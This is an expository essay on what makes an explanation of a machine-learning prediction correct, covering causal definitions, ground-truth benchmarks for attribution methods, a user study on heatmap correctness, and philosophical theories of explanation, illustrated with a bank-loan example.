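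This supports Karimi, because a more detailed causal model of the program settles the disagreement between the definitions. Other additions to the model are harder to justify by looking at the program. Suppose the bank merely labels each refusal "income only", "debt only" or "both", and someone adds these labels to the SCM as steps on the way to the refusal. If we hold the first two labels at their actual value, "no", and improve the applicant's income, "both" no longer applies, no other label replaces it, and the refusal disappears. Her low income is now a cause in its own right even under the modified definition, and so is her debt.

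Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about. That seems fair, but it means the verdict depends partly on what the modeler cares about.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on values that nobody in the case had. Adapting Halpern's example of two companies that pollute a river, suppose the applicant gets 100 penalty points for her income and 60 for her debt, and the bank refuses anyone with 80 or more. Under the modified definition, only her income is a cause. Under the two earlier definitions, her debt is also a cause if an income can get, say, 50 points, because with that score she would be refused with her debt points but not without them. If the only possible scores for income are 0 and 100, her debt is not a cause.

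### Normality, and causes that guide action

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone are not enough to capture causality, and added judgements about what is normal. A case in his later paper shows why. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, yet all three definitions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because the poison without the antidote would have killed the victim.

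One can avoid this verdict by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one in which the assassin adds the poison anyway. An SCM doesn't rank situations by how normal they are, so someone has to supply that ranking. In a dispute about a loan, that could mean deciding whether it is normal for a person of the applicant's age to have debts.

Beckers instead chooses a definition for how well it guides action. Suppose an applicant in the earlier example earns 250,000 and began with a deposit of 50,000, so her savings are 125,000. The bank approves her loan, and would have done so whatever her income, because the deposit alone adds 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 to the total. Her income is also enough by itself, but an income of 200,000 would not be. Beckers therefore counts her earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 as an actual cause of the approval. This is useful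 to her if she is considering a job that pays 200,000 and wonders whether she could also spend her savings.

Under Halpern's modified definition, her income would only be part of a cause. Like the two earlier definitions, Beckers's definition makes low income and high debt separate causes when each was enough for a refusal. His analysis assumes a perfectly known causal model without randomness, so the disagreement doesn't come from missing information.

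### Explanations for a particular listener

A cause may still be a poor explanation if the listener already knows about it. In Halpern and Pearl (2005), *Causes and Explanations*, an explanation is always relative to the situations that a listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for her if

- the outcome occurs in all of those situations;
- the fact would be enough to cause the outcome in every one of them where the fact holds;
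- the explanation contains nothing superfluous;
- she considers the fact possible but doesn't already know it.

Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is a man with lung cancer who worked for years with asbestos. An explanation of his cancer needs to give the listener whichever fact they don't already know, either that he worked with asbestos or that asbestos causes cancer. The same approach gives the following results for the applicant with a low income and a high debt.

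| What she already knows | What would explain the refusal |
|---|---|
| The bank's rule, but not how it classed her income and debt | "Your income was too low", or "Your debt was too high" |
| How the bank classed them, but not the rule | The rule |
| Both | Nothing |
| Neither, and she thinks the bank may refuse only people with both problems | Both problems together |

The last row follows a forest fire example in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024). Depending on what someone already knows, lightning and a dropped match either each explain the fire or explain it only together.

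Explanations can also be partial. If Victoria has a tan, a holiday in the Canary Islands explains it in most situations a listener considers possible, but not in those where the islands were cloudy and she went to a tanning salon. If the listener thinks it was sunny with probability 0.9, Halpern and Pearl give the holiday a goodness of 0.9 as an explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker to their account, using work in linguistics and psychology on how people choose what to say in conversation.

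Given an SCM, a definition of cause and a description of what the listener knows, a fact either meets the conditions for an explanation or it doesn't, so a bank that gives the wrong fact has made a mistake. This standard is hard to apply because a bank sends much the same letter to thousands of people who know different things.

### When nothing would have changed the decision

If we ask only what would have changed a decision, we can miss why it was made, as a hiring example from Beckers shows. Billy rejects every religious candidate, Cindy rejects every non-religious candidate, and a candidate needs approval from both. A religious candidate would therefore still have been rejected if she had not been religious. The decision passes a common test of fairness, under which changing a protected characteristic must not change the outcome. Yet Billy did reject her because of her religion. Her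 religion counts as a cause under Beckers's definition, and also under Halpern's modified definition, because the latter allows us to hold fixed the fact that Cindy did not reject her.

This is useful to someone who wants to complain about Billy, but of little use to someone who wants the job. We can work out from the SCM alone how Billy and Cindy would have treated any candidate, but it doesn't determine which of those facts a fair process must consider.

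The bank can tell the applicant with low income and high debt that either problem alone was enough for a refusal, and that she would have to fix both to get the loan. That explanation is correct under every definition of "the reason" discussed here, so the bank doesn't have to choose between them. It is also more useful to her than a letter that names one cause.

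## How do explanation methods score when the right answer is known?

Researchers can test explanation methods against a known right answer by building the data or the predictor themselves. They hide a shape in an image, say, or write the equations behind a set of job applications, and then check whether a method finds what they put there. Such tests have exposed serious errors, but they haven't settled which method is best. A method that ranks first on one test can rank near the bottom on another, partly because what counts as the right answer differs between tests. In some, it is the inputs that carry information about the outcome in the data, while in others it is the inputs that change the predictor's output.

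### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted Tetris-like T and L shapes in small grey images. In the simplest task, each image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and the predictor has to identify which. In harder tasks, the shapes move and rotate, multiply the background instead of adding to it, or appear together in combinations that the predictor has to distinguish. The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. The researchers ran 16 methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP, on three kinds of predictor. Their answer key is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy, so it describes the data.

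Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so parts of the background become suppressor variables that a predictor can use to subtract the noise covering the shape. Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on random noise, and no method was best in every test. When the shapes moved or appeared in combinations on smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the predictor at all scored higher than nearly all of the methods.

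A method can score low here even when it describes the predictor correctly. In the simplest task, the linear predictor was 90 per cent accurate when the shape made up 3 per cent of the mixture on random noise, and 100 per cent accurate when it made up only 2 per cent on smoothed noise. It probably did better on smoothed noise because it used the background to cancel noise. If so, a faithful explanation has to give the background some importance. One of the scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of all importance that falls on the planted shape. In the earlier example of two microphones, Gradient correctly gives the predictor's weights of 0.70 and −0.71, but its importance mass accuracy would be only 0.70/1.41, or about 0.50.

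The edge detector's success also shows that a method can score well on the test by finding the shape, whether or not the predictor used it. The researchers advise caution about the task with moving shapes, because those shapes stood out unusually clearly.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the suppressors before training by whitening the images, which replaces the pixels with uncorrelated mixtures of pixels. They compared five whitening transformations, again with 16 methods. Three of the transformations raised the average scores on smoothed noise nearly to the level for random noise, but the gains varied a good deal between methods and predictors. They conclude that whitening offers no general protection against suppressors.

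They also applied the transformations to the two-variable problem behind the microphone example. Only partial regression, which removes from each input whatever the other inputs predict, made the suppressor's weight zero, but on the images it was one of the two least effective transformations. Even its success with two variables is less than it seems. With the earlier numbers, partial regression replaces X1 with X1 − 1.01 × X2, the same subtraction the predictor used to perform. The traffic microphone disappears from the explanation because the subtraction now happens before the predictor, but the system as a whole still depends on that microphone.

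### When the predictor ignores what researchers planted

A predictor may also reach the right answer without using everything that researchers planted. Faber and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, about tests of explanations for graph neural networks, which make predictions about sets of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule. A common test plants a "house", a square with a triangular roof, in a larger graph and trains the predictor to recognise it. But the square or the triangle alone can be enough for the right prediction, according to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021). If the predictor uses only the triangle, an accurate explanation marks just three of the house's five points and scores lower for missing the other two.

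*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak predictor may use an entirely different rationale from the planted one, and that some answer keys can be recovered by picking points or links at random. Its generator of artificial graphs, ShapeGGen, is designed to avoid these problems. The paper tested eight methods on artificial and real graphs, and they failed when the correct explanation was large.

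The objection also applies to benchmarks with more realistic data. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules with known reasons for their labels, and also finds limitations in existing explanation methods for graph networks. But the reason a molecule has a certain label need not be the predictor's reason for assigning it. XAI-TRIS partly addresses this problem, because importance mass accuracy doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out planted pixels that the predictor may not need. However, it still penalises an explanation for reporting background pixels that the predictor does use. To do better, researchers have to check whether the predictor uses the planted feature, or derive the correct explanation from the predictor itself.

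### A watermark on cats and dogs

In a well-known case from 2019, researchers applied LRP to a predictor that distinguished horses from cars, and the method highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the predictor seemed to be using it as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a finding shows what a predictor has learned.

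The researchers added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three sets of networks. For the first set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark. For the second, half of each had it, and for the third, none did. The researchers confirmed that the first set had learned to rely on the watermark by measuring AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation of the classes. The first set scored 0.92 on images like those in its training, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the equal mix scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

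The researchers compared five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which traces a network's activity back to the pixels. In all three sets of networks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. If importance showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have received far more of it in the first set than in the others, but it received the most in the networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether training had made the watermark informative or merely common explained 2 or 3 per cent.

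The researchers also reversed the coding of the images, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the area less importance when the watermark was present. This is probably because such methods in effect multiply a pixel's influence by its value, so a bright pixel gets more importance when high numbers stand for bright pixels.

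Clark and colleagues conclude that the importance mostly reflects conspicuous features of the test image, largely independent of the network. The study is good evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't reveal a shortcut, and it casts doubt on the horse example. But the conclusion about independence goes somewhat further than the evidence. Scores for networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and an explanation of those outputs should give it some importance. The researchers compared importance with how each network had been trained. They had every test image both with and without the watermark, so they could have measured its effect in each case more directly by the change in output between the two versions.

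### Taking the key from the predictor

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* defines the correct importance of a part of the input as the predictor's output with that part minus its output without it. If the predictor has learned an irrelevant pattern, this answer key includes that pattern, so the objection by Faber and colleagues doesn't apply.

The framework starts from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose interchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and feet, determine their species. Its training data includes birds with missing parts, so that removing a part doesn't produce an image unfamiliar to the model. The framework turns the birds into silhouettes, then turns each outline into a time series. A separate test uses tables with three numerical inputs, and its answer key records the effect of lowering one input by a hundredth of its range.

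The main score, similarity, is the overlap between the key and the explanation when each adds up to 1. A perfect explanation scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT (compares the network's activity with a baseline) | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
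| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series, two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE (derives rules from similar cases) | – | – | 0.78 |

LIME has the lowest similarity score on silhouettes. But it comes first, with 0.93, on a score that measures how well an explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, while Gradient scores 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers had given LIME images already divided into segments, which helped it separate the bird from the background but not find the parts of the bird that mattered. So even when the right answer is known, ranking the methods requires someone to decide which mistakes matter more.

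Gradient's near-perfect score on tables comes almost entirely from the choice of key, because for a small enough step, the change in the output is just the gradient times the step size. A different intervention would favour another method, as with the deletion scores discussed earlier. For the refused applicant and the bank's predictor, a key based on small steps gives a similarity of 1 for Gradient and 0.71 for Integrated Gradients with an empty form as its baseline. If the key instead recorded the effect of setting each entry to zero, Gradient would score 0.71 and Integrated Gradients would score 1.

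These results help both sides of the dispute. Karimi can point out that the predictor's own causal model supplied definite correct answers once the researchers specified an intervention. But someone who thinks the real problem is an unstated question can reply that a different intervention would have reversed the ranking for the same predictor and applicant. Removing one part at a time also gives zero importance to parts that can replace each other, such as a beak and a pair of wings that are each enough to identify a bird.

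### Changing a fact behind a text

People reading an explanation of a language model usually want to know how a concept, such as a job applicant's gender, affects its output, rather than how a single word does. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark of short restaurant reviews, was the first to test such explanations with controlled changes. People rewrote some of the reviews to change one concept, such as the diner's opinion of one aspect of the restaurant. The difference between the model's outputs for the original and rewritten reviews serves as the correct effect. Popular explanation methods often did no better than a simple baseline that compared reviews with matching concepts.

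*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model. Its equations cover three settings: interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each equation computes a concept, such as education, from its causes and a random influence. The language model GPT-4o then turns the concepts into a text, following a template and a description of the writer's personality.

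The researchers follow Pearl's three steps to find out how a text would have read if the applicant's gender had been different. They keep all the outside influences, including the template and the personality, change the gender, and recompute whatever depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the new text, always choosing the most probable next word because random choices would introduce differences unrelated to gender. The correct effect is again the change in the predictor's output, so the answer key describes the predictor, but the SCM determines which two texts to compare.

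They tested eight methods on five predictors, three of which they had trained on these data. Matching methods look for an existing text that has the changed concept but otherwise resembles the original, then compare the predictor's outputs for the two texts. The table gives average results for the seven methods that explain single predictions. An error of 0 is perfect. The order score is how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. A perfect method scores 1, and random ranking scores about 0.5.

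| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44 and 0.45 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts (two versions) | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Counterfactual texts written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the predictor's activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

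The best method did especially well on DeBERTa, a predictor trained on these data, with an error of 0.16. Its error was 0.48 on GPT-4o, which was not trained on them. The method may therefore work best when the predictor resembles the network that does the matching.

On CEBaB, texts written by a language model had scored better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because language models are good at imitating how people edit text, and people wrote CEBaB's answer key. An editor who changes an applicant's gender may leave the rest of the statement alone. In LIBERTy's SCM, gender also affects education and work experience, so the new statement may describe a different career. LIBERTy's texts are also longer and cover different subjects, so the difference in answer keys may not explain the whole reversal.

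The benchmark also shows how far a predictor can depart from the data. By the researchers' measure, gender has a true effect of 1.27 on a nurse's risk of violence. Changing gender moved the output of Qwen-2.5, which they had trained on the data, by 1.31. It moved the output of Llama-3.1, which they had not trained on the data, by only 0.23. An explanation that called gender a major influence would be right about the nurses and Qwen but wrong about Llama.

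LIBERTy is the best example so far of what Karimi proposes. An SCM supplied correct answers, which exposed large errors in methods that people use. This was possible because the researchers wrote the equations and recorded every outside influence. They don't claim the equations describe real nurses or applicants, and they call their answer key "silver" rather than gold because the texts are artificial. An employer with real applications could run its predictor on any text, but would still need to know what an applicant would have written if she had been a man.

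### Networks with a planted algorithm

To test explanations of internal mechanisms, researchers can build a known algorithm into the network itself. Tracr, a compiler, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, so its users know where each step takes place. Compiled weights differ greatly from trained weights. InterpBench therefore trains its networks to respond to interventions on chosen components as a given algorithm responds to interventions on its steps.

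The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly uses ordinary language models, in which researchers haven't planted a known algorithm. It scores a proposed circuit by how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour when researchers overwrite the rest of the network, and a proposed variable by interchange interventions. A high score shows that an explanation predicts the results of those interventions, but other explanations may predict them too, since small networks have many circuits and algorithms that pass such tests. Even when researchers have planted an algorithm and so know one correct answer, a method that finds a different one may also be right.

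### What people learn from a correct explanation

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it would help people if the explanations they read were always correct. The researchers showed 200 people irregular curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Curves in class A had an added peak and curves in class B had an added valley, but random peaks and valleys of similar size made these hard to spot. A heatmap marked the part of each curve that the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the heatmap in the right place, apart from some noise to make it look realistic. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the right part.

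Participants practised on 20 curves, learning after each one what the AI had decided. They then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
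| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness mattered, since people with the two least correct heatmaps did little better than guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent correctness was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a slight improvement. A developer who raises a method's correctness from 85 to 100 per cent therefore can't assume that users will notice.

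The average for fully correct heatmaps combines very different scores. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Participants' own impressions were also a poor guide to how well they had understood. When the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent when the heatmaps were fully correct.

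The researchers generated the classes and heatmaps themselves instead of using a real predictor and explanation method. This let them set correctness exactly, but it leaves open whether the errors of real methods have the same effect. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help.

Even a fully correct heatmap showed participants only which part of the input the AI had used. They had to work out for themselves that a peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B. A sentence stating this rule would have saved them that work without being any more correct than the heatmap.

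## Can an explanation be correct without a causal model?

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that each extra unit of savings on her form would add 2 points to her score. That statement is true or false of the bank's predictor, whatever causes people to save. Some who disagree with Karimi conclude that an explanation can be correct just by stating something true about a function. Others think that correctness depends on how someone uses the explanation, that some correct explanations are mathematical rather than causal, or that an explanation succeeds when it helps somebody.

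### Explanations as statistics of functions

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanation methods do for functions what the mean and the median do for data, which is to reduce something complicated to a few numbers. They define a statistic of a function as a mapping

F: 𝓕(ℝ^d) × 𝒫(ℝ^d) × ℝ^d → ℝ^k.

It takes a function f with d inputs, a probability distribution over those inputs and one particular input x, and returns k numbers. Many statistics need only some of these. For the bank's predictor, f = income + 2 × savings, and the refused applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12, examples include:

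| Statistic | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | f and x | 1 for income, 2 for savings |
| SHAP (treating the inputs as independent) | f, x and the distribution | −5 for income, +4 for savings |
| Approved form with the smallest total change | f and x | income 40, savings 20 |
| Error rate | f and the distribution, including who repaid | share of applicants misclassified |

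Computing any of these doesn't require a causal model of the borrowers. SHAP and the error rate do depend on the borrowers, but only on how often each kind occurs, which is information at the lowest level of Pearl's ladder.

People can misinterpret a correct number. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect, is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Similarly, someone may see that a method gives sex an importance of zero and wrongly conclude that the predictor is fair. Bordt and colleagues therefore ask whether a statistic has an interpretation, meaning that it captures an intuitive concept and is clearly linked to it.

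Nobody can strictly prove that a formal definition captures an intuitive concept, because the concept is informal, but there are ways to argue for it. One is convergence. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they had all captured the same idea. Another is derivation, which means listing the properties that any good definition should have and proving that only one definition has them. The physicist Richard Cox argued in this way that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability.

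Feature attribution methods are all presented as measuring which inputs are important, but instead of converging they give very different answers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be capturing one concept. They are right, but an individual method can still have an interpretation. The derivative measures the effect of a small change to an entry. Shapley values can even be derived, since only one formula has the four properties listed earlier, but the derivation leaves open what the predictor's output means when some inputs are missing.

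In their view, two kinds of explanation do have an interpretation. One is the anchor, a condition under which nearly all inputs get the same output. For example, the bank refuses everyone with an income of at most 50 and savings of at most 14, because the highest possible score in this group is 78. The other is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would need to change to get a different output.

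Using a counterfactual explanation as advice still requires causal knowledge, because the applicant cannot learn from any statistic of f whether her savings would rise with her income.

### Mean, median and mechanism

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply interpretations. If five people have incomes of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 200, the mean is 70 and the median is 40, and it would be absurd to collect datasets to find out which is the better summary. The analogy explains why the benchmarks in the previous section ranked methods so differently, since each answer key in effect favoured one statistic.

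Benchmarks are still useful once someone has chosen the statistic to estimate. Statisticians routinely compare different ways of estimating the same quantity, and Freiesleben and König argue that researchers can likewise compare XAI methods by speed and accuracy if the purpose is to estimate a specific quantity.

A harder problem for this view is that two networks can compute the same function in different ways. In the earlier example, a network copied its input into both A and B and computed Y = A OR B. A network with a single copy, A, gives the same output for every input, so every statistic of the function is the same for both. Yet a failure of A would not affect the first network's output, but could make the second's wrong. Bordt and colleagues concede that some explanation methods depend on a network's weights as well as its function, and for these methods they would define statistics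 of the weights. Their framework could then distinguish the two networks, but only because a network's weights and layout amount to the equations of its causal model.

They extend the analogy to research on the insides of networks, much of which computes statistics of activations. For example, a measurement of how accurately a probe reads a property from the activations can be correct without any intervention. Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers usually want to claim more. Saying that a circuit computes something, or that a feature controls a behaviour, means that changing the circuit or feature would change something else, which a probe's accuracy can't show.

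Even the derivative has a causal reading, because it gives the effect of a small change to an entry. Karimi could therefore accept most of the table as answers to questions about the predictor's own causal model. But for questions about inputs and outputs, that model is just the formula f, so an engineer learns nothing more by calling it causal.

### A correct answer for each use

An input can play different roles in the same function, depending on the data. Suppose a predictor computes X1 + X2. If X1 = Y − X2, X2 is a suppressor variable, as in the earlier example. If instead Y = X1 + X2 and the two inputs are independent, X2 is itself informative about Y. The predictor's derivative with respect to each input is 1 in both cases. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple predictor without knowing how its training data were generated.

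This brings them close to Karimi's position. They write that the data-generating process determines whether an input is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, a suppressor or something confounded with it. They also praise his earlier work with colleagues on causal recourse as an example of a well-defined problem. Defining the problem allowed the researchers to show that recourse advice generally requires the true SCM, and then to design methods that need less causal knowledge.

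They differ from Karimi on what makes an explanation correct. Karimi considers an explanation correct if it matches the true structural causal model (SCM), whatever the question. They expect several notions of correctness because different people, such as a developer, a physician and a regulator, need different information.

| Who asks | Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs does the predictor use, so that I can remove the rest? | the predictor |
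| Physician | Does it rely on confounded features with no biological relevance? | the predictor and the causes behind the data |
| Regulator | Does sex or race unduly affect who gets hired? | the predictor, the causes behind the data, and a standard for what is undue |

A complete SCM of the data and the predictor would supply every fact in the last column, as Karimi could reply, but it would not supply the standard for what is undue, and the developer doesn't need most of the model. Haufe and colleagues' best-developed requirement, the statistical association property, isn't causal either, since one can check it without knowing the direction of any arrow in the causal graph.

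They want researchers first to find out what users need to know, then to state a formal problem, design a method, analyse it and test it on data with known answers. Robustness and other refinements come last. They acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what a physician wanted, so they recommend seeking agreement among people from several disciplines. That is sensible, but without such a proof, an explanation can meet its formal standard perfectly and still answer the wrong question.

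### When a language model explains a person's choice

A similar demand applies when an AI explains a human decision. Researchers have trained language models to predict people's choices between gambles and to give reasons for them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a correct prediction with a plausible reason isn't yet an explanation, because a system could predict the choice from correlations and then make up a reason to fit it.

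Suppose someone refuses a bet on a coin toss that would win her 110 or lose her 100, and a language model generates the explanation that she is averse to losses. Losses may count double for her, or she may just dislike a wide spread of outcomes. To test which, we can add 100 to every outcome and offer her a choice between a certain 100 and a coin toss for 210 or nothing. The spread is the same, but she can no longer lose anything. If she judges gains and losses from zero and only losses bother her, she should now take the gamble, which is worth 105 on average. If the spread bothers her, she may well refuse again.

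Wang therefore wants anyone who claims to explain a decision to specify a target, such as a preference, a rule of thumb, what the person paid attention to or the influence of the setting. The evidence should distinguish the proposed account from the output of a system that merely generates plausible stories. The claim should cover only the task and population that the researchers tested.

Wang deliberately takes no side between causal and other theories of explanation. Wang's argument supports the view that an unstated question is a large part of the problem, but it also supports Karimi's position, because the decisive evidence in the example comes from changing the gamble and seeing what the person does. Even with a well-chosen target, an explanation still needs such evidence. Reasons that sound right are weak evidence, even from the person who made the choice. In one experiment that Wang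 cites, people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly switched.

### Causal histories

Philosophers were debating whether all explanation is causal long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give someone information about what caused it. A car crash, for example, has many causes. If one person blames a bald tyre, another the driver's drinking and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless, Lewis thinks all three can be right about the crash's causal history. They disagree only about which part matters most for some purpose, such as assigning blame or preventing another crash.

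Lewis also describes something close to the ground truth that Karimi has in mind. Among the true statements about an event's causal history, one contains all the rest, and he calls it the whole explanation. Nobody is likely ever to know it, let alone tell it. The explanations people give are pieces of it, and they can be quite indirect. An explainer may say only what did not happen, for instance that a CIA man was present by pure coincidence when a head of state dropped dead. By this standard, a bank gives an applicant some explanation if it tells her that no employee saw her form, because that rules out a prejudiced loan officer.

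Given an agreed definition of cause, a complete causal model would therefore determine the whole explanation, but not which part of it to give. Lewis has his own definition of cause but says that his thesis doesn't depend on it. However, the dispute over Halpern and Pearl's definitions shows that the choice can matter. Lewis adds that there is no one right way to divide a causal history into separate causes. His account helps Karimi against one common argument, because two explanations can differ without either being wrong, for example by describing different parts of the causal history. But it also makes correctness easy to achieve, since even a useless explanation can be correct. A letter that mentions only that the applicant was born gives true information about the causal history of the decision to refuse her.

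Karimi also cites the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties causal explanation to interventions. On this view, a good explanation identifies the applicant's low income as one of the causes and also shows how the result would have been different if her income had been different, so it needs some of the bank's formula. An SCM suits this account very well because it can be used to answer every such question about its variables, but it doesn't determine which variables to include or which changes to consider.

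### The question behind a "why"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the wording alone rarely determines which question someone is asking. In his theory, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what sort of reason counts as relevant.

The alternatives matter for the same reason as in the earlier example of economic growth. In an example from *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, hunger might explain why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it alone, but not why Adam ate it and Satan didn't, if Satan was just as hungry. An SCM can handle such contrasts once someone states them.

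The relevance relation causes more trouble. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) tells the story of a guest who asks about a tower that casts a long shadow over his host's terrace. The host says that he built it in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette, who would have been 175 that year, and so made it 175 feet high. A servant later says that the host had killed a woman he loved, and that he built the tower high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love to her. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but here the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen concludes that the direction of explanation can depend on context.

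The story doesn't show that explanation can run against causation, though. If the servant is right, the host's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before he built the tower. In a causal model that includes the wish, the arrows run from the wish to the height to the shadow. If the servant and the host disagree about why he chose that height, the context of the guest's question can't show who is telling the truth.

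Kitcher and Salmon object that if van Fraassen puts no objective limits on relevance, anything can explain anything. A bank could then choose astrology as its relevance relation and explain a refusal by the applicant's star sign. A causal model would rule this out because moving her birthday to another date in the same year would not change the decision. So van Fraassen is persuasive about how much a question leaves unsaid, but something about the world has to limit the answers.

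### Explanations from mathematics

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some explanations of physical facts aren't causal. In one of his examples, a mother fails every time she tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. In another, nobody ever managed to walk through the old town of Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. On such a walk, a person has to leave each part of town as often as she enters it, except where she starts and finishes, so at most two parts can have an odd number of bridges, but all four parts of Königsberg did.

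Lange thinks a mathematical explanation works by showing that the result had to happen, with a necessity stronger than that of any causal law. The mother would still have failed if the laws of physics had been different. Lange doesn't rule out mentioning causes in such an explanation, but using mathematics isn't enough to make an explanation mathematical in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* points out that mathematics can help to explain why Halley's comet returns about every 75 years, but there it only keeps track of causes such as gravity.

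The same kind of explanation exists in machine learning. Take the earlier example of two inputs that are each +1 or −1 and an outcome that is their product. Nobody has ever trained a linear predictor that gets all four cases right, because no such predictor exists. A linear predictor computes a score a × x1 + b × x2 + c and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. To get all four cases right, it would need positive scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and scores of zero or less for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two scores would then have a positive sum and the last two would not, but both sums equal 2c.

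A complete structural causal model of every training run would imply that each run failed and show how each ended up with its weights. Someone could read all of it without noticing that the next run must fail too. The short proof explains why it must, and the proof is correct without any model of how training works. This seems to me a clear case in which the best explanation of a fact about predictors isn't causal.

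A defender of the causal view can still point out that the mother's failure depends on something she could change. With 24 strawberries she would succeed, and an SCM that includes the number of strawberries gives that answer. Some philosophers go further and argue that such explanations are really causal because they rely on ordinary facts, for example that strawberries don't vanish or multiply while someone hands them out.

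Craver and Povich (2017) raise a different problem in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, which is that Lange's account misses the direction of explanation in his own examples. Suppose another mother does share her strawberries equally among three children. It follows with the same necessity that she didn't have 23. But her success doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. The reason may be that she bought 24. Likewise, if a predictor gets all four cases right, it can't be linear, but the reason it isn't linear is that an engineer chose another design. The mathematical necessity holds in both directions, so something else has to show which way the explanation runs, and in these cases causation is a natural place to look.

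### Understanding instead of truth

All of these theories assume that a correct explanation has to be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) proposes relaxing this requirement. Páez thinks that XAI should aim at understanding, and that statements that aren't strictly true can help people understand. Scientists routinely use idealised models this way, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". A simple formula that approximates a complicated predictor could likewise help a doctor or a parole officer understand it.

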